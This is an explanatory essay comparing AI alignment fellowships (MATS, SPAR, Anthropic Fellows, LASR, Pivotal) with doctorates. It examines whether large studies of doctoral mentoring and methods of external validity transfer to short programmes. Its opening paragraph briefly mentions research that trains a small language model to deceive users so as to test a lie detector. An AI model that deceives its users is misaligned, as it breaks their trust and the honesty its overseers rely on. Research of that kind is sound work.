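# Does evidence on doctoral advising apply to short AI alignment fellowships?

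## How does an alignment fellowship differ from a doctorate?

AI alignment research is the attempt to make powerful AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it is experimental. A researcher might train a small language model to deceive its users, then check whether a proposed lie detector catches it. Another might try to work out what the internal parts of a trained network compute. The AI company Anthropic lists both kinds of work among its research areas, along with techniques for keeping very capable systems honest and for keeping them harmless when someone tries to make them misbehave. Other alignment researchers do mathematical theory, and programmes that train alignment researchers usually also admit people working on AI policy and security.

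Most sciences train their researchers through the doctorate. A doctoral student spends several years at a university under an advisor (called a supervisor in Britain), who is nearly always a faculty member with a doctorate. The advisor helps the student find a problem, reads drafts, often pays for the work from a grant, has a say in when the thesis is good enough, and later writes recommendation letters for hiring committees. Many new PhDs then take a postdoc, a temporary research job lasting a few years, in another research group. The head of that group serves as the postdoc's mentor and is partly an employer and partly a teacher.

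Large studies link scientists' later careers to who their doctoral advisers were. In AI alignment, however, much of the training happens in fellowships. An alignment fellowship is a selective programme, usually full-time and a few months long, in which the participant does alignment research under a named mentor. Participants are called fellows, or "scholars" or "mentees" in some programmes. People who run or fund these programmes would like to know which doctoral findings they can use when they choose mentors and set the length of a cohort. That depends partly on how closely fellowships resemble doctorates.

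### Inside one fellowship: MATS

MATS, a nonprofit, has trained more than 527 researchers since late 2021. Its summer 2026 cohort, the largest to that point, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, and fellows committed 40 hours a week from June through August. Mentors often share projects, so not every fellow has a private mentor, but there are few fellows per mentor by university standards. In *Supervision during PhD*, a survey of PhD holders by the Belgian research fund F.R.S.-FNRS, most respondents had shared their supervisor with one to four other doctoral candidates.

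MATS pays for nearly everything. Under the terms it set out for applicants, summer fellows got a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, a private room, meals and travel. Funding will rise for the twelve-week cohort that starts in January 2027, to $6,400 a month and a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks. The first autumn cohort, part of what MATS describes as a shift to three fellowships a year, falls between these two. It is a little shorter, running for ten weeks from 28 September to 4 December, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*.

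How those weeks go depends on the stream, which is a group of mentors and fellows with a shared research agenda. In the stream led by Anthropic's researchers, mentors pitch projects at the start, fellows spend about a week trying some out, and from week two each fellow works with the mentor who pitched their chosen project. A theory stream, which studies when people can justifiably trust an AI system, also aims to settle topics by week two. In other streams, the mentor assigns the direction and the fellow decides how to pursue it. Fellows then have eight to ten weeks for the research itself. They traditionally submit a research plan around the midpoint and present their results at a symposium at the end. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan the project and get past obstacles.

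Many fellows then stay on. They can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, during which MATS expects them to work with high autonomy. Its published figures for how many do so differ slightly. Approximately 75% of fellows continue, according to the guide for summer applicants, while over 80% receive an extension, according to MATS's autumn announcement. The figure of roughly 80% on MATS's summer programme page is the acceptance rate among fellows who applied for an extension. By any of these figures, the extension is a large part of the programme. MATS puts it at about 60% of all the time that fellows spend there. This is consistent with three quarters of fellows adding six months to a twelve-week start, which would make the extension 62% of fellow-time. If those same fellows each added twelve months, it would be 76%.

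Most fellows therefore spend longer in MATS than the three months it advertises. Those who take the shorter extension spend about nine months in the programme, and those who take the longer one spend about fifteen, which would be well into the second year of a doctorate.

### Four other programmes

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is the program that least fits the usual definition of a fellowship. It is part-time and remote, and its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects. The Anthropic Fellows Program, by contrast, involves four months of full-time work under researchers from a single company. It began in AI safety and now has five workstreams, including reinforcement learning and machine learning systems, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, so a current fellow may not be doing alignment research.

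The other two are in London. LASR Labs puts participants into teams of three or four under one supervisor, and its whole thirteen-week programme is aimed at writing and submitting a paper. Pivotal is closer to MATS. Its fellows meet weekly with an outside mentor, one-to-one, and with a research manager, and strong projects can be extended by up to six months. Pivotal's *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* describes the nine-week core programme as full-time.

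The natural academic comparison is a doctorate in computer science. For people who finished one in the United States in 2024, the median time was 5.6 years from the start of the doctoral programme and 7.0 years from the start of graduate school. These figures come from *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile*, a table published by NCSES, the federal agency that tracks the scientific workforce.

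| Programme | Length | Hours a week | Who mentors | Usual output | Usual next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US doctorate in computer science | Median 5.6 years | Usually full-time | A faculty member | Thesis and peer-reviewed papers | Industry, a university post or a postdoc |
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, then an optional 6 to 12 months | 40 | Researchers at AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes | A research project and a symposium presentation, often a paper | Work in AI safety or security |
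| SPAR | 3 months, with options to extend | 5 to 20 | Professionals, academics and some late-stage PhD students | A project for a demo day, sometimes a paper | Part-time or full-time roles in AI safety, or more work with the mentor |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months, possible extension | 40 | Anthropic researchers | A public output, usually a paper | A job at Anthropic (over 40% of earlier fellows got an offer) or safety work elsewhere |
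| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | Full-time | One experienced researcher per team | An academic-style paper | A technical AI safety job |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks, then up to 6 months | Full-time | Outside researchers from government, companies and nonprofits | A paper or policy brief, sometimes blog posts | Research or policy work, sometimes a PhD |

The fellowship rows are based on recruitment pages, which exist to attract applicants. That hardly matters for dates and weekly hours, but the last column calls for more caution because programmes choose which alumni to mention and what counts as a job in AI safety.

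### Hours with the mentor

Months are a crude measure of how much mentoring someone receives, since a student can belong to a group for a year and barely see its head. A better measure would also count the hours the student and mentor spend talking.

The most usable figure for doctorates comes from the UK Research Supervision Survey, which asked supervisors about their work. Its report put a typical student's supervision at about 60 hours a year from the main supervisor and 25 from a second one, according to Times Higher Education's *PhD supervision ‘undervalued’ by UK universities*. Assuming a four-year doctorate, though lengths vary, that comes to 240 hours with the main supervisor, or 340 with both.

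Supervisors may well overstate their own hours, and students report fewer. Nature (2025) surveyed more than 3,700 doctoral students around the world, and about half reported less than one hour a week with their supervisor. Among students in the United States, the share was 48% (Nature Portfolio, 2025). One hour a week, 45 weeks a year, for the 5.6 years of a median US computer science doctorate comes to 252 hours. If the survey answers hold across a whole degree, nearly half of US students finish with less than that.

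How often PhD students meet their supervisors also varies widely around any such average. Of the 836 PhD holders F.R.S.-FNRS surveyed, 178 had met their supervisor several times a week and 168 less than once a month.

MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, or 10 to 12 hours over the main programme. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group that hosts one of the streams, often get two or three hours a week, so perhaps 24 to 36 hours over twelve weeks. Some of the autumn biosecurity streams default to one meeting of 30 to 60 minutes a week, and ten half-hour meetings would total only five hours. Fellows also share some of this time. One interpretability mentor uses the weekly hour for a group meeting, and a LASR supervisor oversees a whole team.

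These counts leave out messages, which many MATS mentors commit to answering within a day or so. The counts also leave out the other people a beginner learns from. A fellow also learns from the research manager and the people working nearby, and a doctoral student from the rest of the research group.

Mentorship time during the extension is harder to estimate, because MATS promises continued mentorship without giving a number of hours. If the weekly hour continues, a fellow who stays for six more months gets about 38 hours in total. One who stays for twelve more months gets about 64, which is roughly what a British doctoral student gets from the main supervisor in a year.

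A fellow who leaves after twelve weeks has had about a twentieth of the contact in the 240-hour doctorate, and a fellow who takes the longest extension has had about a quarter. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the number of weeks, since weekly contact is similar. The doctorate's sixty hours a year is about 1.3 hours in each of 45 working weeks, and the MATS minimum is one hour a week. A fellow who gets that hour sees more of a mentor each week than about half of *Nature*'s respondents saw of theirs.

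### Where the two diverge

Alignment fellowships and doctorates differ in length, the mentors' experience, where people go afterwards, and how they publish. What carries over from doctoral advising to fellowships depends on these differences.

In American computer science, a doctoral student and advisor work together for five or six years. The core of a fellowship lasts between nine weeks and four months, and an extension can bring the total to more than a year. Fellows usually complete one project in that time, although MATS notes that fellows at the Alignment Research Center tend to work on several.

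Doctoral advisors have normally finished a doctorate and won a faculty post before taking on students. Alignment mentors can be much closer to their own training. SPAR typically looks for mentors with the research experience of a late PhD student or someone who has completed MATS. According to MATS, Nina Panickssery was a MATS fellow in summer 2023, then joined Anthropic, and has since mentored several SPAR and MATS cohorts. Anthropic lists her as a possible mentor for its 2026 fellows. The field also has experienced mentors, such as Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability stream at MATS and has worked with about 60 of its fellows, which would be a large number of doctoral students to advise over a whole career.

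The doctorate is the standard route into university research, and 46% of PhD students name academia as their first choice, according to an analysis of *Nature*'s survey data covered in Times Higher Education's *PhD students ‘lack support for careers outside academia’* (2026). Fellows mostly go to AI companies, nonprofits and bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, though a minority start or resume a PhD. The contrast is weaker in computer science, where NCSES data show that the share of new doctorates with academic jobs lined up, leaving postdocs aside, fell from 53% (206 of 391) in 2004 to 28% (378 of 1,372) in 2024.

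Doctorates and fellowships differ in what form the research is published in and who checks it. Examiners judge a doctoral thesis, and referees judge the journal and conference papers that come out of it. A fellow's work may also go to referees, or it may be posted directly online. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the alignment organisation Apollo Research, published pieces from his MATS period on LessWrong, a public forum where alignment researchers post. Panickssery's MATS project became a paper that won an award at a major computational linguistics conference. Pivotal counts policy briefs and blog posts among its normal outputs. LASR Labs follows academic practice most closely and had three papers in the main programme of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, but it also accepts a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) as a finished product.

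It is hard to tell how many fellows publish at all. Anthropic told applicants for its 2026 cohorts that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers, but the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* listing gives that figure for only one earlier cohort. MATS claims more than 215 research publications over four years, or about two for every five people it has trained. Most papers have several authors, so the share of its fellows who have co-written one could be much higher.

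## What do studies of doctoral and postdoctoral mentoring find?

Large studies of scientific mentoring start from academic genealogies, databases of who trained whom. The Academic Family Tree, for example, is a website where volunteers enter advisors and their students. Researchers link the names to publication records, then look at which advisors' students went on to publish, win prizes or train their own students. This work is part of the science of science, the quantitative study of research and research careers, where trainees are usually called protégés or mentees.

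The results are hard to interpret because good students seek out good advisors, and good advisors can pick among many applicants. Students of eminent scientists would therefore tend to do well even if those scientists taught them nothing. A mentor effect is the difference a mentor makes to a protégé's later work, compared with having another mentor or none. A selection effect is a difference in outcomes that comes from how students and advisors choose each other. Assigning students to advisors at random would separate the two effects, but it could harm the students' careers. The large studies instead compare students who ended up with different advisors through these choices.

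### Students of future prizewinners

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) make the most careful attempt to deal with selection, in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*. Their data covered 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published 1,167,518 papers between 1960 and 2017. They matched each mentor who would later win a scientific prize with other mentors whose careers had looked the same up to the year of the prize. If students judge advisors by their visible records, the future prizewinners and their matches should attract students of about the same ability. The future prizewinners differ in having a skill that nobody has rewarded yet, the ability to do prizewinning research.

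They matched mentors on eleven traits: discipline, gender, year of first publication, number of papers, citations, h-index, the standing of the journals they published in, number of students, number of coauthors, topic and university rank. A scientist with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. Traits that change over a career, such as citations, had to match year by year.

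No two scientists have identical records, so the technique, called coarsened exact matching, matches people whose records are similar. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) used it to compare grant applicants in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, and set out the steps. The researcher divides each variable into bands, so that 143 and 151 citations might fall in the same band, and groups people who share a band on every variable. The researcher then discards any group that doesn't include both treated and untreated people, and compares outcomes within the remaining groups. In the mentoring study, the "treatment" is having a mentor who will later win a prize.

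Protégés who graduated before their mentor's prize were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves as protégés of the lookalikes. They were also 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences and 1.8 times as likely to reach a high citation rank. Ma and colleagues found similar ratios (5.7, 4.3 and 2.0) among protégés who had graduated at least ten years before the prize, when few students could have predicted it.

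Those are raw ratios. In regressions that adjusted for other differences between the protégés, Ma and colleagues' estimates fell to 2.1 for prizes and 1.4 for academy election. The estimate was 1.5 for becoming a "superstar", meaning someone with a prize, academy membership and a place in the top quarter for citations. The paper's abstract gives a two- to fourfold increase, which is closer to the raw ratios than to the adjusted ones. The adjusted estimates are also imprecise. The published standard errors imply 95% intervals of about 1.5 to 2.9 for prizes and about 1.03 to 2.0 for academy election, so the effect on election could be close to nothing.

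Neither the regression estimates nor the raw ratios are clearly better. The regressions adjust for the protégé's own citations and number of coauthors, but a good mentor may well have increased both. If so, the adjustment removes part of the effect the study was meant to measure. The raw ratios avoid that problem but don't correct for any differences the matching missed.

The abstract also reports that the models explain 34 to 44% of the variance in protégé success. That range reflects every variable in the models, including the protégé's own citations, and not just the mentor's contribution. Adding the variable for having a mentor who later won a prize raised the variance explained by one percentage point for each of the three outcomes.

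The matching may have missed differences between students, because it balances the mentors and only infers from that that their students are balanced too. A student who visits two labs with equal publication records may notice that one is working on something more exciting. An advisor who is good at picking problems may also be good at picking applicants. The eleven traits don't measure either of these.

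Ma and colleagues checked whether the two sets of protégés were alike. Both sets got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, went on to advise similar numbers of students, and had similar IQs in a sample from Mensa. But the first jobs and the advising came after years of training, so they cannot establish that the protégés were alike at the start. Mensa admits only people with very high scores, which leaves little room for a difference to appear.

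One comparison did show a difference. For about ten years after graduation, protégés of the lookalikes received more citations than protégés of future prizewinners (37 a year against 28), but then the order reversed. Ma and colleagues infer from the slow start that their estimates are conservative, since an early lead usually grows. The students may also have differed from the beginning, perhaps because future prizewinners attract people who are willing to spend years on a hard problem with few early results.

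### Doctoral advisors and postdoctoral mentors

Many scientists train under a graduate mentor and then a postdoctoral mentor, so researchers can compare the two relationships. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, drew 18,856 sets of a trainee, a graduate mentor and a postdoctoral mentor from the life sciences part of the Academic Family Tree. They describe these in the abstract as 18,856 researchers, but there are 12,853 different trainees because some appear in several sets. Most worked in neuroscience.

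Liénard and colleagues counted trainees as successful if they went on to train at least one doctoral student or postdoc. About 60% never did. For the rest, the researchers also looked at how many people each one trained per decade.

Trainees did better under mentors who had trained many people, and the postdoctoral mentor's record mattered more than the graduate mentor's. Each additional person the postdoctoral mentor had trained per decade was associated with 8.9% higher odds that a trainee would have an independent research career. The postdoctoral mentor's professional age also had a small positive association with those odds, while the graduate mentor's age had none.

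Liénard and colleagues based the "intellectual synthesis" in their title on an analysis of paper abstracts. They converted each researcher's abstracts into a vector of 400 numbers that captures their vocabulary, and measured how close the vectors were. In simple comparisons, trainees were more likely to stay in research if their two mentors worked on dissimilar things and their own papers resembled the work of both. The synthesis interpretation is that successful trainees take something from each mentor and combine them.

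The evidence for synthesis is weaker than the title suggests. In the model that included all the variables, the trainee's similarity to the graduate mentor did not improve the fit. That leaves only the difference between the two mentors and the similarity of the trainee's work to the postdoctoral mentor's. A person who combined two fields would fit this pattern, but so would a person who left one field and learned another.

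Selection could also explain the stronger link with postdoctoral mentors. A professor hiring a postdoc can read the applicant's papers, whereas a doctoral advisor often has only grades and references. Postdoctoral mentors can therefore select more accurately, and the more successful ones have more applicants to choose from. Liénard and colleagues found no sign that trainees gained from moving to a more prolific mentor than their first, but this does not settle whether prolific mentors hire stronger people. Missing data are also a problem, since only 2,109 of the 18,856 sets had the information needed for the final model.

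Longer postdoctoral training did not predict success, but the data included no training as short as three months, so this result doesn't show that three-month programmes are long enough. The average postdoc lasted a little under three years in 1970 and 4.1 years in 2015.

### Large groups, and the people who leave them

When Ma and colleagues published their results, Roberta Sinatra, who studies scientific careers, told Chemistry World that the analysis was impressive but left out protégés who never published or who quit early. She suggested that prizewinning mentors might have more failures among their students if they were too busy with their own careers to help the weaker ones.

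Sinatra later worked on *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which followed mentees in chemistry, physics and neuroscience and counted those who left. The published version covers 1.5 million scientists, according to Slashdot's *Study reveals lab size impacts PhD students academic careers*. An earlier version, *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022), covers 309,654 scientists and describes the method.

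A mentee's group is everyone with the same mentor who graduated within five years before or after the mentee. A group counts as large if it is in the top quarter by size for a given graduation year, and small if it is in the bottom quarter. A mentee "survives" if they train at least one person of their own within 25 years, so the preprint covers only people who graduated by 1995.

Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia* reported from the preprint that, among physicists who graduated in 1990, 61% of mentees from small groups survived in academia, compared with 33% from large ones. In the published version, survival rates between the 1980s and 1995 were 38 to 48% lower for mentees from large groups than for those from small ones. Mentees of more productive mentors also survived less often.

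Among the survivors, however, people from large groups had more citations and trained more people. Small groups can still produce more trainees overall because more of their mentees survive. In physics, 61% of mentees from small groups survived, compared with 33% from large groups. Suppose, for illustration, that each survivor from a small group trains six people and each survivor from a large group trains nine. A comparison of survivors alone would favor large groups by 50%, but 100 mentees who start in small groups would produce 366 trainees, while 100 who start in large groups would produce 297. In the preprint, once dropouts were counted, mentees from small groups had higher average citations in all three fields and trained more people in physics and neuroscience.

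Xing and colleagues suggest that mentees in large groups compete for the mentor's time. This is plausible, and consistent with the published paper's finding that successful mentees from large groups had typically written more papers as first author with the mentor as last author. In laboratory science, that order usually means that the student did most of the work and the mentor led the group. These mentees may have received more of the mentor's attention, or they may have been the strongest students, whom the mentor had good reason to back.

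There are other possible explanations for the gap. A large laboratory may hire people to run experiments without expecting them to become professors, and its members may get better offers from industry. The genealogy could also produce some of the gap, because volunteers are more likely to enter a scientist who became well known, along with that scientist's advisor, than one who left after the doctorate. If an obscure advisor's only recorded student is the one who succeeded, the data will show a small group with a 100% survival rate. Xing and colleagues found similar results when they defined survival by publications instead of trainees, but their data still left out people whom nobody had entered.

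### Working closely with the mentor

Ma and colleagues found that protégés were more successful when they studied different topics from their mentor's and coauthored only a small share of their papers with the mentor. The finding surprised them because hiring committees often look for the person who will carry on a famous scientist's research.

The coauthorship result partly reflects how Ma and colleagues measured coauthorship, which was as joint papers' share of everything the protégé ever wrote. If two protégés each write five papers with their advisor, one who writes ten papers in total has a joint share of 50%, while one who writes 200 has a share of 2.5%. A long and productive career therefore lowers the share whether or not independence helped. Adjusting for the protégé's citations would remove some of this effect, though probably not all.

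*Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*, a preprint by Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026), separates mentees' publications during training from those that came later. It covers 239,931 pairs of mentors and mentees in the biosciences and counts papers in "citation-elite" journals, those in the top 5% on each of three citation measures. Only 2.6% of journals qualify, but in about three quarters of the pairs the mentee had already published in one during training, a period the study extends to three years past graduation to allow for slow publication.

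During training, mentees who published in citation-elite journals had written a larger share of their papers with their mentor than similar mentees who did not, by nearly half a standard deviation. After training, the association reversed. Among mentees who still published in these journals, each extra ten percentage points of training papers written with the mentor was associated with 4.0% fewer such papers a year over the next five years, and 2.3% fewer over twenty. The same ten-point increase was associated with only about a tenth of a percentage point lower chance of publishing in one of these journals at all. Mentees with more fellow trainees also did better during training and somewhat worse afterwards.

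Keeping one's collaborators had a more lasting association with output. Zeng and colleagues checked how many of the people who had coauthored papers with the mentor and mentee were still writing with the mentee in the first three years after training. Mentees who retained ten percentage points more of these collaborators published 5.4% more papers in citation-elite journals in years four to ten, and 2.7% more in years six to twenty. Because retention preceded these papers, later success cannot have caused it. But some people may simply be better at both keeping collaborators and writing papers. A mentee's publishing rate in these journals during training correlated at about 0.8 with their rate afterwards, far more strongly than anything Zeng and colleagues measured about the mentoring.

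These findings are not a reason to write less with one's mentor, and Zeng and colleagues warn against using their results that way. Liénard and colleagues found that protégés who wrote more papers with their graduate mentor went on to train more people, and the first-author papers of successful mentees from large groups also point in the opposite direction. The results may conflict because one measure counts joint papers and the other takes their share of a student's total. A student with six joint papers out of twelve has collaborated more than a student with two out of two, but has half the joint share.

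The findings on research topics are easier to reconcile. Liénard and colleagues found that trainees whose work resembled their postdoctoral mentor's at the end of training were more likely to stay in research. Zeng and colleagues found that mentees who kept more of their training topics published 0.35 more citation-elite papers a year over the first five years, but 0.29 fewer over ten years and 1.03 fewer over twenty. Ma and colleagues looked at honours that usually come late in a career and found the best results among people who had moved away from their mentor's topics. A young scientist may do well to start on the mentor's problems, where help is available, and leave them later. This is a guess from three different outcomes in different samples, and nobody has followed one group of mentees through the whole sequence.

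### Who is missing from the data

These samples differ in whom they let in and in what they count as success.

| Study | To be in the sample, a protégé needed | Success means |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | A recorded mentor who belonged to a matched group | A prize, academy election or a high citation rank |
| Liénard and colleagues | A recorded doctoral mentor and a recorded postdoctoral mentor | Training at least one researcher, then training more |
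| Xing and colleagues (preprint) | A genealogy entry that matched a publication record | Training at least one researcher, then citations and number of trainees |
| Zeng and colleagues | At least one paper with the mentor by graduation | Papers per year in citation-elite journals |

The largest visible loss of data comes from requiring a joint paper. This excluded 57% of the 556,256 pairs that Zeng and colleagues had linked to publication records. Some of those pairs probably wrote joint papers that the database failed to link to both people. Others will have included a student who never finished a paper, or whose advisor took no part in the research. If a mentor's main contribution is helping a struggling student reach a first publication, this sample includes the students who succeeded and few of those who did not, so it cannot show how much the mentor helped.

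Liénard and colleagues have a similar problem. Everyone in their data had already obtained a postdoc, so the study cannot measure how much doctoral advisors helped students get that far. This may be part of why graduate mentors appear to matter less than postdoctoral mentors. Xing and colleagues set out to count dropouts, but even they could include only people who appear in both the genealogy and a publication database.

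When able mentors select able students, mentoring usually looks more effective than it is. Omitting people who left can bias the results in either direction, because it hides both the harm done by mentors who drive students out and the benefit of mentors who keep students from leaving. The raw ratios reported by Ma and colleagues are therefore hard to treat even as an upper limit on mentors' effect.

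The four large studies are also not fully independent, because gaps in one volunteer-entered database could affect all of them. Liénard et al., Xing et al. and Zeng et al. relied on this database, the Academic Family Tree, and Ma et al. used it to supplement an official database of dissertations. The comparisons are also nearly always between one mentor and another, so they provide little evidence about how someone would fare with no mentor.

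### Five ways mentoring could change a career

Five mechanisms, or ways that mentoring changes what happens to the protégé, could explain these results, but none of the studies isolates any one of them.

Research skill is the ability to carry a project through, from designing an experiment to writing it up. In Zeng and colleagues' data, the students who worked closely with a mentor and published well during training may have been acquiring this skill. They may also have been helping with papers that the mentor could have written without them, which would help explain why their advantage did not last. Liénard and colleagues' result about dissimilar mentors is some evidence that trainees gained skill, if they learned different methods from each mentor.

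The favoured explanation for the success of future prizewinners' students is research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing. In Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020), Brian Uzzi, one of the study's authors, argues that protégés pick up how their mentors come up with research questions, along with other unwritten habits. That would explain why the best of them could move to new topics and still do well, and also why they started slowly, since controversial work takes time to win recognition. But Ma and colleagues did not measure what passed between mentor and student, and they say future research should. Students who already had good taste might have chosen the same mentors.

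Contacts are people a protégé meets through the mentor who later collaborate with the protégé, share information or offer jobs. The retained coauthors in Zeng and colleagues' study are the most direct evidence for contacts. Contacts could also explain the apparent benefit of dissimilar mentors, as Liénard and colleagues acknowledge, because mentors in different fields know different people.

A protégé can also borrow the mentor's reputation, through coauthorship or a recommendation. Ma and colleagues matched mentors on their visible standing, so reputation should have helped both sets of protégés about equally at graduation, and their similar first jobs suggest that it did. The benefit could have become unequal later, because a protégé may win a prize long after the mentor has won one, when the mentor is well placed to nominate people. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific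 topics* cites earlier work showing that prizes have become concentrated in a small network of elite scientists and their mentees. In Ma and colleagues' regressions, having a mentor in the National Academy of Sciences roughly doubled a protégé's odds of election to it, a larger effect than having a future prizewinner as mentor. That result could come from taste and skill, or from the mentor knowing the existing members, who elect new ones.

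The last mechanism is commitment to research, meaning the wish to stay in it and the persistence to do so. The closest measure is survival, so the main source is Xing and colleagues, and the second is Liénard and colleagues' first outcome. Survival is a poor measure of commitment because it also depends on other things, such as the supply of academic jobs. It fell in all three of Xing's fields from the 1970s onwards, and Liénard and colleagues attribute a similar decline in the life sciences to a shortage of academic posts. A physicist from a large group who never trained a student may have lost interest in research, failed to find a university job, or spent thirty productive years in an industrial laboratory.

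## What must be true for a finding to carry over to a different setting?

None of the large mentoring studies was about alignment fellows, so anyone who applies their results to a fellowship is assuming that certain differences don't matter. Many differences are harmless. The results of a drug trial in a rainy city, for example, are still useful in a dry one. A long list of differences therefore doesn't make a doctoral finding irrelevant. The differences that matter are those that would change what a mentor does for a protégé, and they are hard to identify.

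Social scientists call this the problem of external validity, and for a long time they handled it mainly by naming things that could go wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Naming threats looks prudent and avoids the criticism that researchers would invite by stating the assumptions that would justify a transfer. Pearl and Bareinboim, who are computer scientists, try to write those assumptions down exactly, but few social scientists do. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, reviewed the causal studies published in a leading political science journal from 2015 to 2019. Only 11% of the experimental studies and 13% of the observational ones included a formal analysis of external validity in the main text.

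### Four ways the settings can differ

Egami and Hartman sort the differences between a study and its target into people, treatments, outcomes and contexts. In one of their examples, a field experiment in Miami, canvassers reduced voters' prejudice against transgender people for at least three months by talking with them on their doorsteps for ten minutes. The result might not hold for adults who would never have answered the survey (people), with less able canvassers (treatments), for attitudes several years later (outcomes), or in New York in 2020 (contexts).

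Doctorates and alignment fellowships differ in all four respects.

| | Doctoral and postdoctoral studies | Alignment fellowships |
|---|---|---|
| People | Doctoral students and postdocs in established sciences | Selected applicants, who can include both beginners and people with research or engineering careers behind them |
| Treatments | Years under one established mentor, compared with years under another | Nine weeks to four months, plus any extension, under a mentor who may be near the start of a career |
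| Outcomes | Prizes, citations, papers in top journals, trainees of one's own | Jobs in AI safety, papers, preprints, forum posts |
| Contexts | Universities, over several decades | AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes, in a young field |

Egami and Hartman count a difference between settings as a difference in people if the trait varies within the study, and as a difference in context otherwise. If campaigners test a get-out-the-vote drive in one safe district, the competitiveness of elections is part of the context, because they have no results from a competitive district. If they test it across a whole state, they can compare the two kinds of district and adjust for competitiveness. Research experience varies among doctoral students, so researchers could in principle adjust for it. But publishing on a forum hardly appears in the doctoral records, so no reanalysis of them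 could show how it alters a mentor's effect.

Some decisions require only part of a finding to carry over. Egami and Hartman distinguish between generalising the size of an effect and generalising only its sign. A programme deciding whether to pay mentors for a second weekly hour needs to know the size. Someone who suspects that close collaboration makes protégés dependent on their mentors needs only the sign, which is easier to establish. The sign carries over if the effect in the new setting falls within the range of effects that researchers have measured in varied conditions, and those effects all have the same sign. Even this condition is a problem for some of the doctoral findings. In Zeng and colleagues' data, for example, the link between joint papers and success reversed after training.

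### Adjusting for different people

When two populations differ in a trait that researchers have measured, the arithmetic of transfer is simple. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that estimates the effect of a treatment at each age. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall result from Los Angeles would be wrong for New York. To correct it, one keeps the result for each age group and averages them using New York's mix of ages:

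`P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)`

For mentoring, `y` could be writing an independent paper, `x` having a mentor, and `z` the amount of prior research experience. `P` is a probability in the studied population, and `P*` is a probability in the new one. The vertical bar means "given", and `do(x)` means that somebody assigned the treatment, as in a randomised trial, rather than just observing who received it.

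`P(y | do(x), z)` is the chance that people with experience `z` write a paper when an experimenter gives them a mentor, and `P*(z)` is the share of the new population with that level of experience. The formula multiplies the two for each level of experience, and `Σ_z` adds up the results. The left-hand side is the chance of a paper if everyone in the new population had a mentor. Repeating the calculation for people without a mentor and subtracting the result gives the average effect of mentoring.

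Suppose mentoring raises a novice's chance of writing an independent paper from 10% to 30%, and an experienced person's chance from 40% to 45%. If 80% of a group of doctoral students are novices, the average gain is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 percentage points. If only 40% of the fellows in a programme are novices, the average gain is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11 percentage points.

The fellowship would still look more successful. With a mentor, 39% of its fellows would write an independent paper, compared with 33% of the doctoral students, because the fellowship admits more people who would have written one without a mentor. A funder who compared only these rates would conclude that the fellowship had better mentoring, even though its mentoring adds less in this example.

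The formula assumes that people with the same `z` would respond in the same way in both populations, so `P*(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), z)`. Once we know how much experience someone has, knowing whether they are a doctoral student or a fellow must not help us predict how they would do with or without a mentor.

Reweighting a result to match a new population can fail even when the trait used looks sensible. Pearl and Bareinboim change their example so that the trial records language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency is correlated with age but has no effect on the outcome. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but learn languages younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by proficiency would make it wrong. If New Yorkers are older, the result does need adjusting. The proficiency figures could be identical in both cases, so deciding whether to reweight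 requires knowing why the two populations differ.

A fellowship that measured experience by counting applicants' papers could have the same problem. Suppose 80% of its fellows had never published. The formula would predict an average gain of 17 points. But if half of the unpublished fellows were experienced research engineers who had never written up their work, they would gain 5 points each instead of 20, and the true average would be 11.

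The formula also works only for traits that people had before the treatment. It would be wrong to plug in the number of useful contacts a fellow has at the end of a programme, since mentoring is supposed to increase that number. Pearl and Bareinboim give a different formula for such cases, which uses the treatment's effect on `z` in the new population. Here that effect is how many contacts a mentor adds during a fellowship, and we can't get that number from the doctoral studies.

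Adjustment doesn't always change the answer. When Egami and Hartman reweighted the Miami experiment to represent all adults in Florida, using age, sex, ethnicity, ideology, religiosity and party, the estimated effects stayed close to the original ones. The estimates became less precise, as usually happens when a result is projected onto people who weren't in the study.

### There are no twelve-week doctorates

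Reweighting the results to match a fellowship's mix of novices and experienced people can't correct for the difference in program length. Reweighting combines effects that have already been estimated, and nobody has estimated the effect of a doctorate as short as twelve weeks for either group.

Applying findings from years of doctoral advising to a fellowship that lasts weeks requires a guess about how the benefit builds up over time. A twelve-week fellow gets about a twentieth as many contact hours as a doctoral student, so if benefit were proportional to hours, the hypothetical novice's 20-point gain would shrink to 1 point. If most of the benefit came early, perhaps because a mentor stops beginners from starting hopeless projects, the novice might still gain 10 points. If the benefit came only after a student had watched one project fail and had time to start another, the novice might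 gain nothing. Comparing doctorates of four, five and six years would do little to distinguish these possibilities, because they differ mainly in the first few months.

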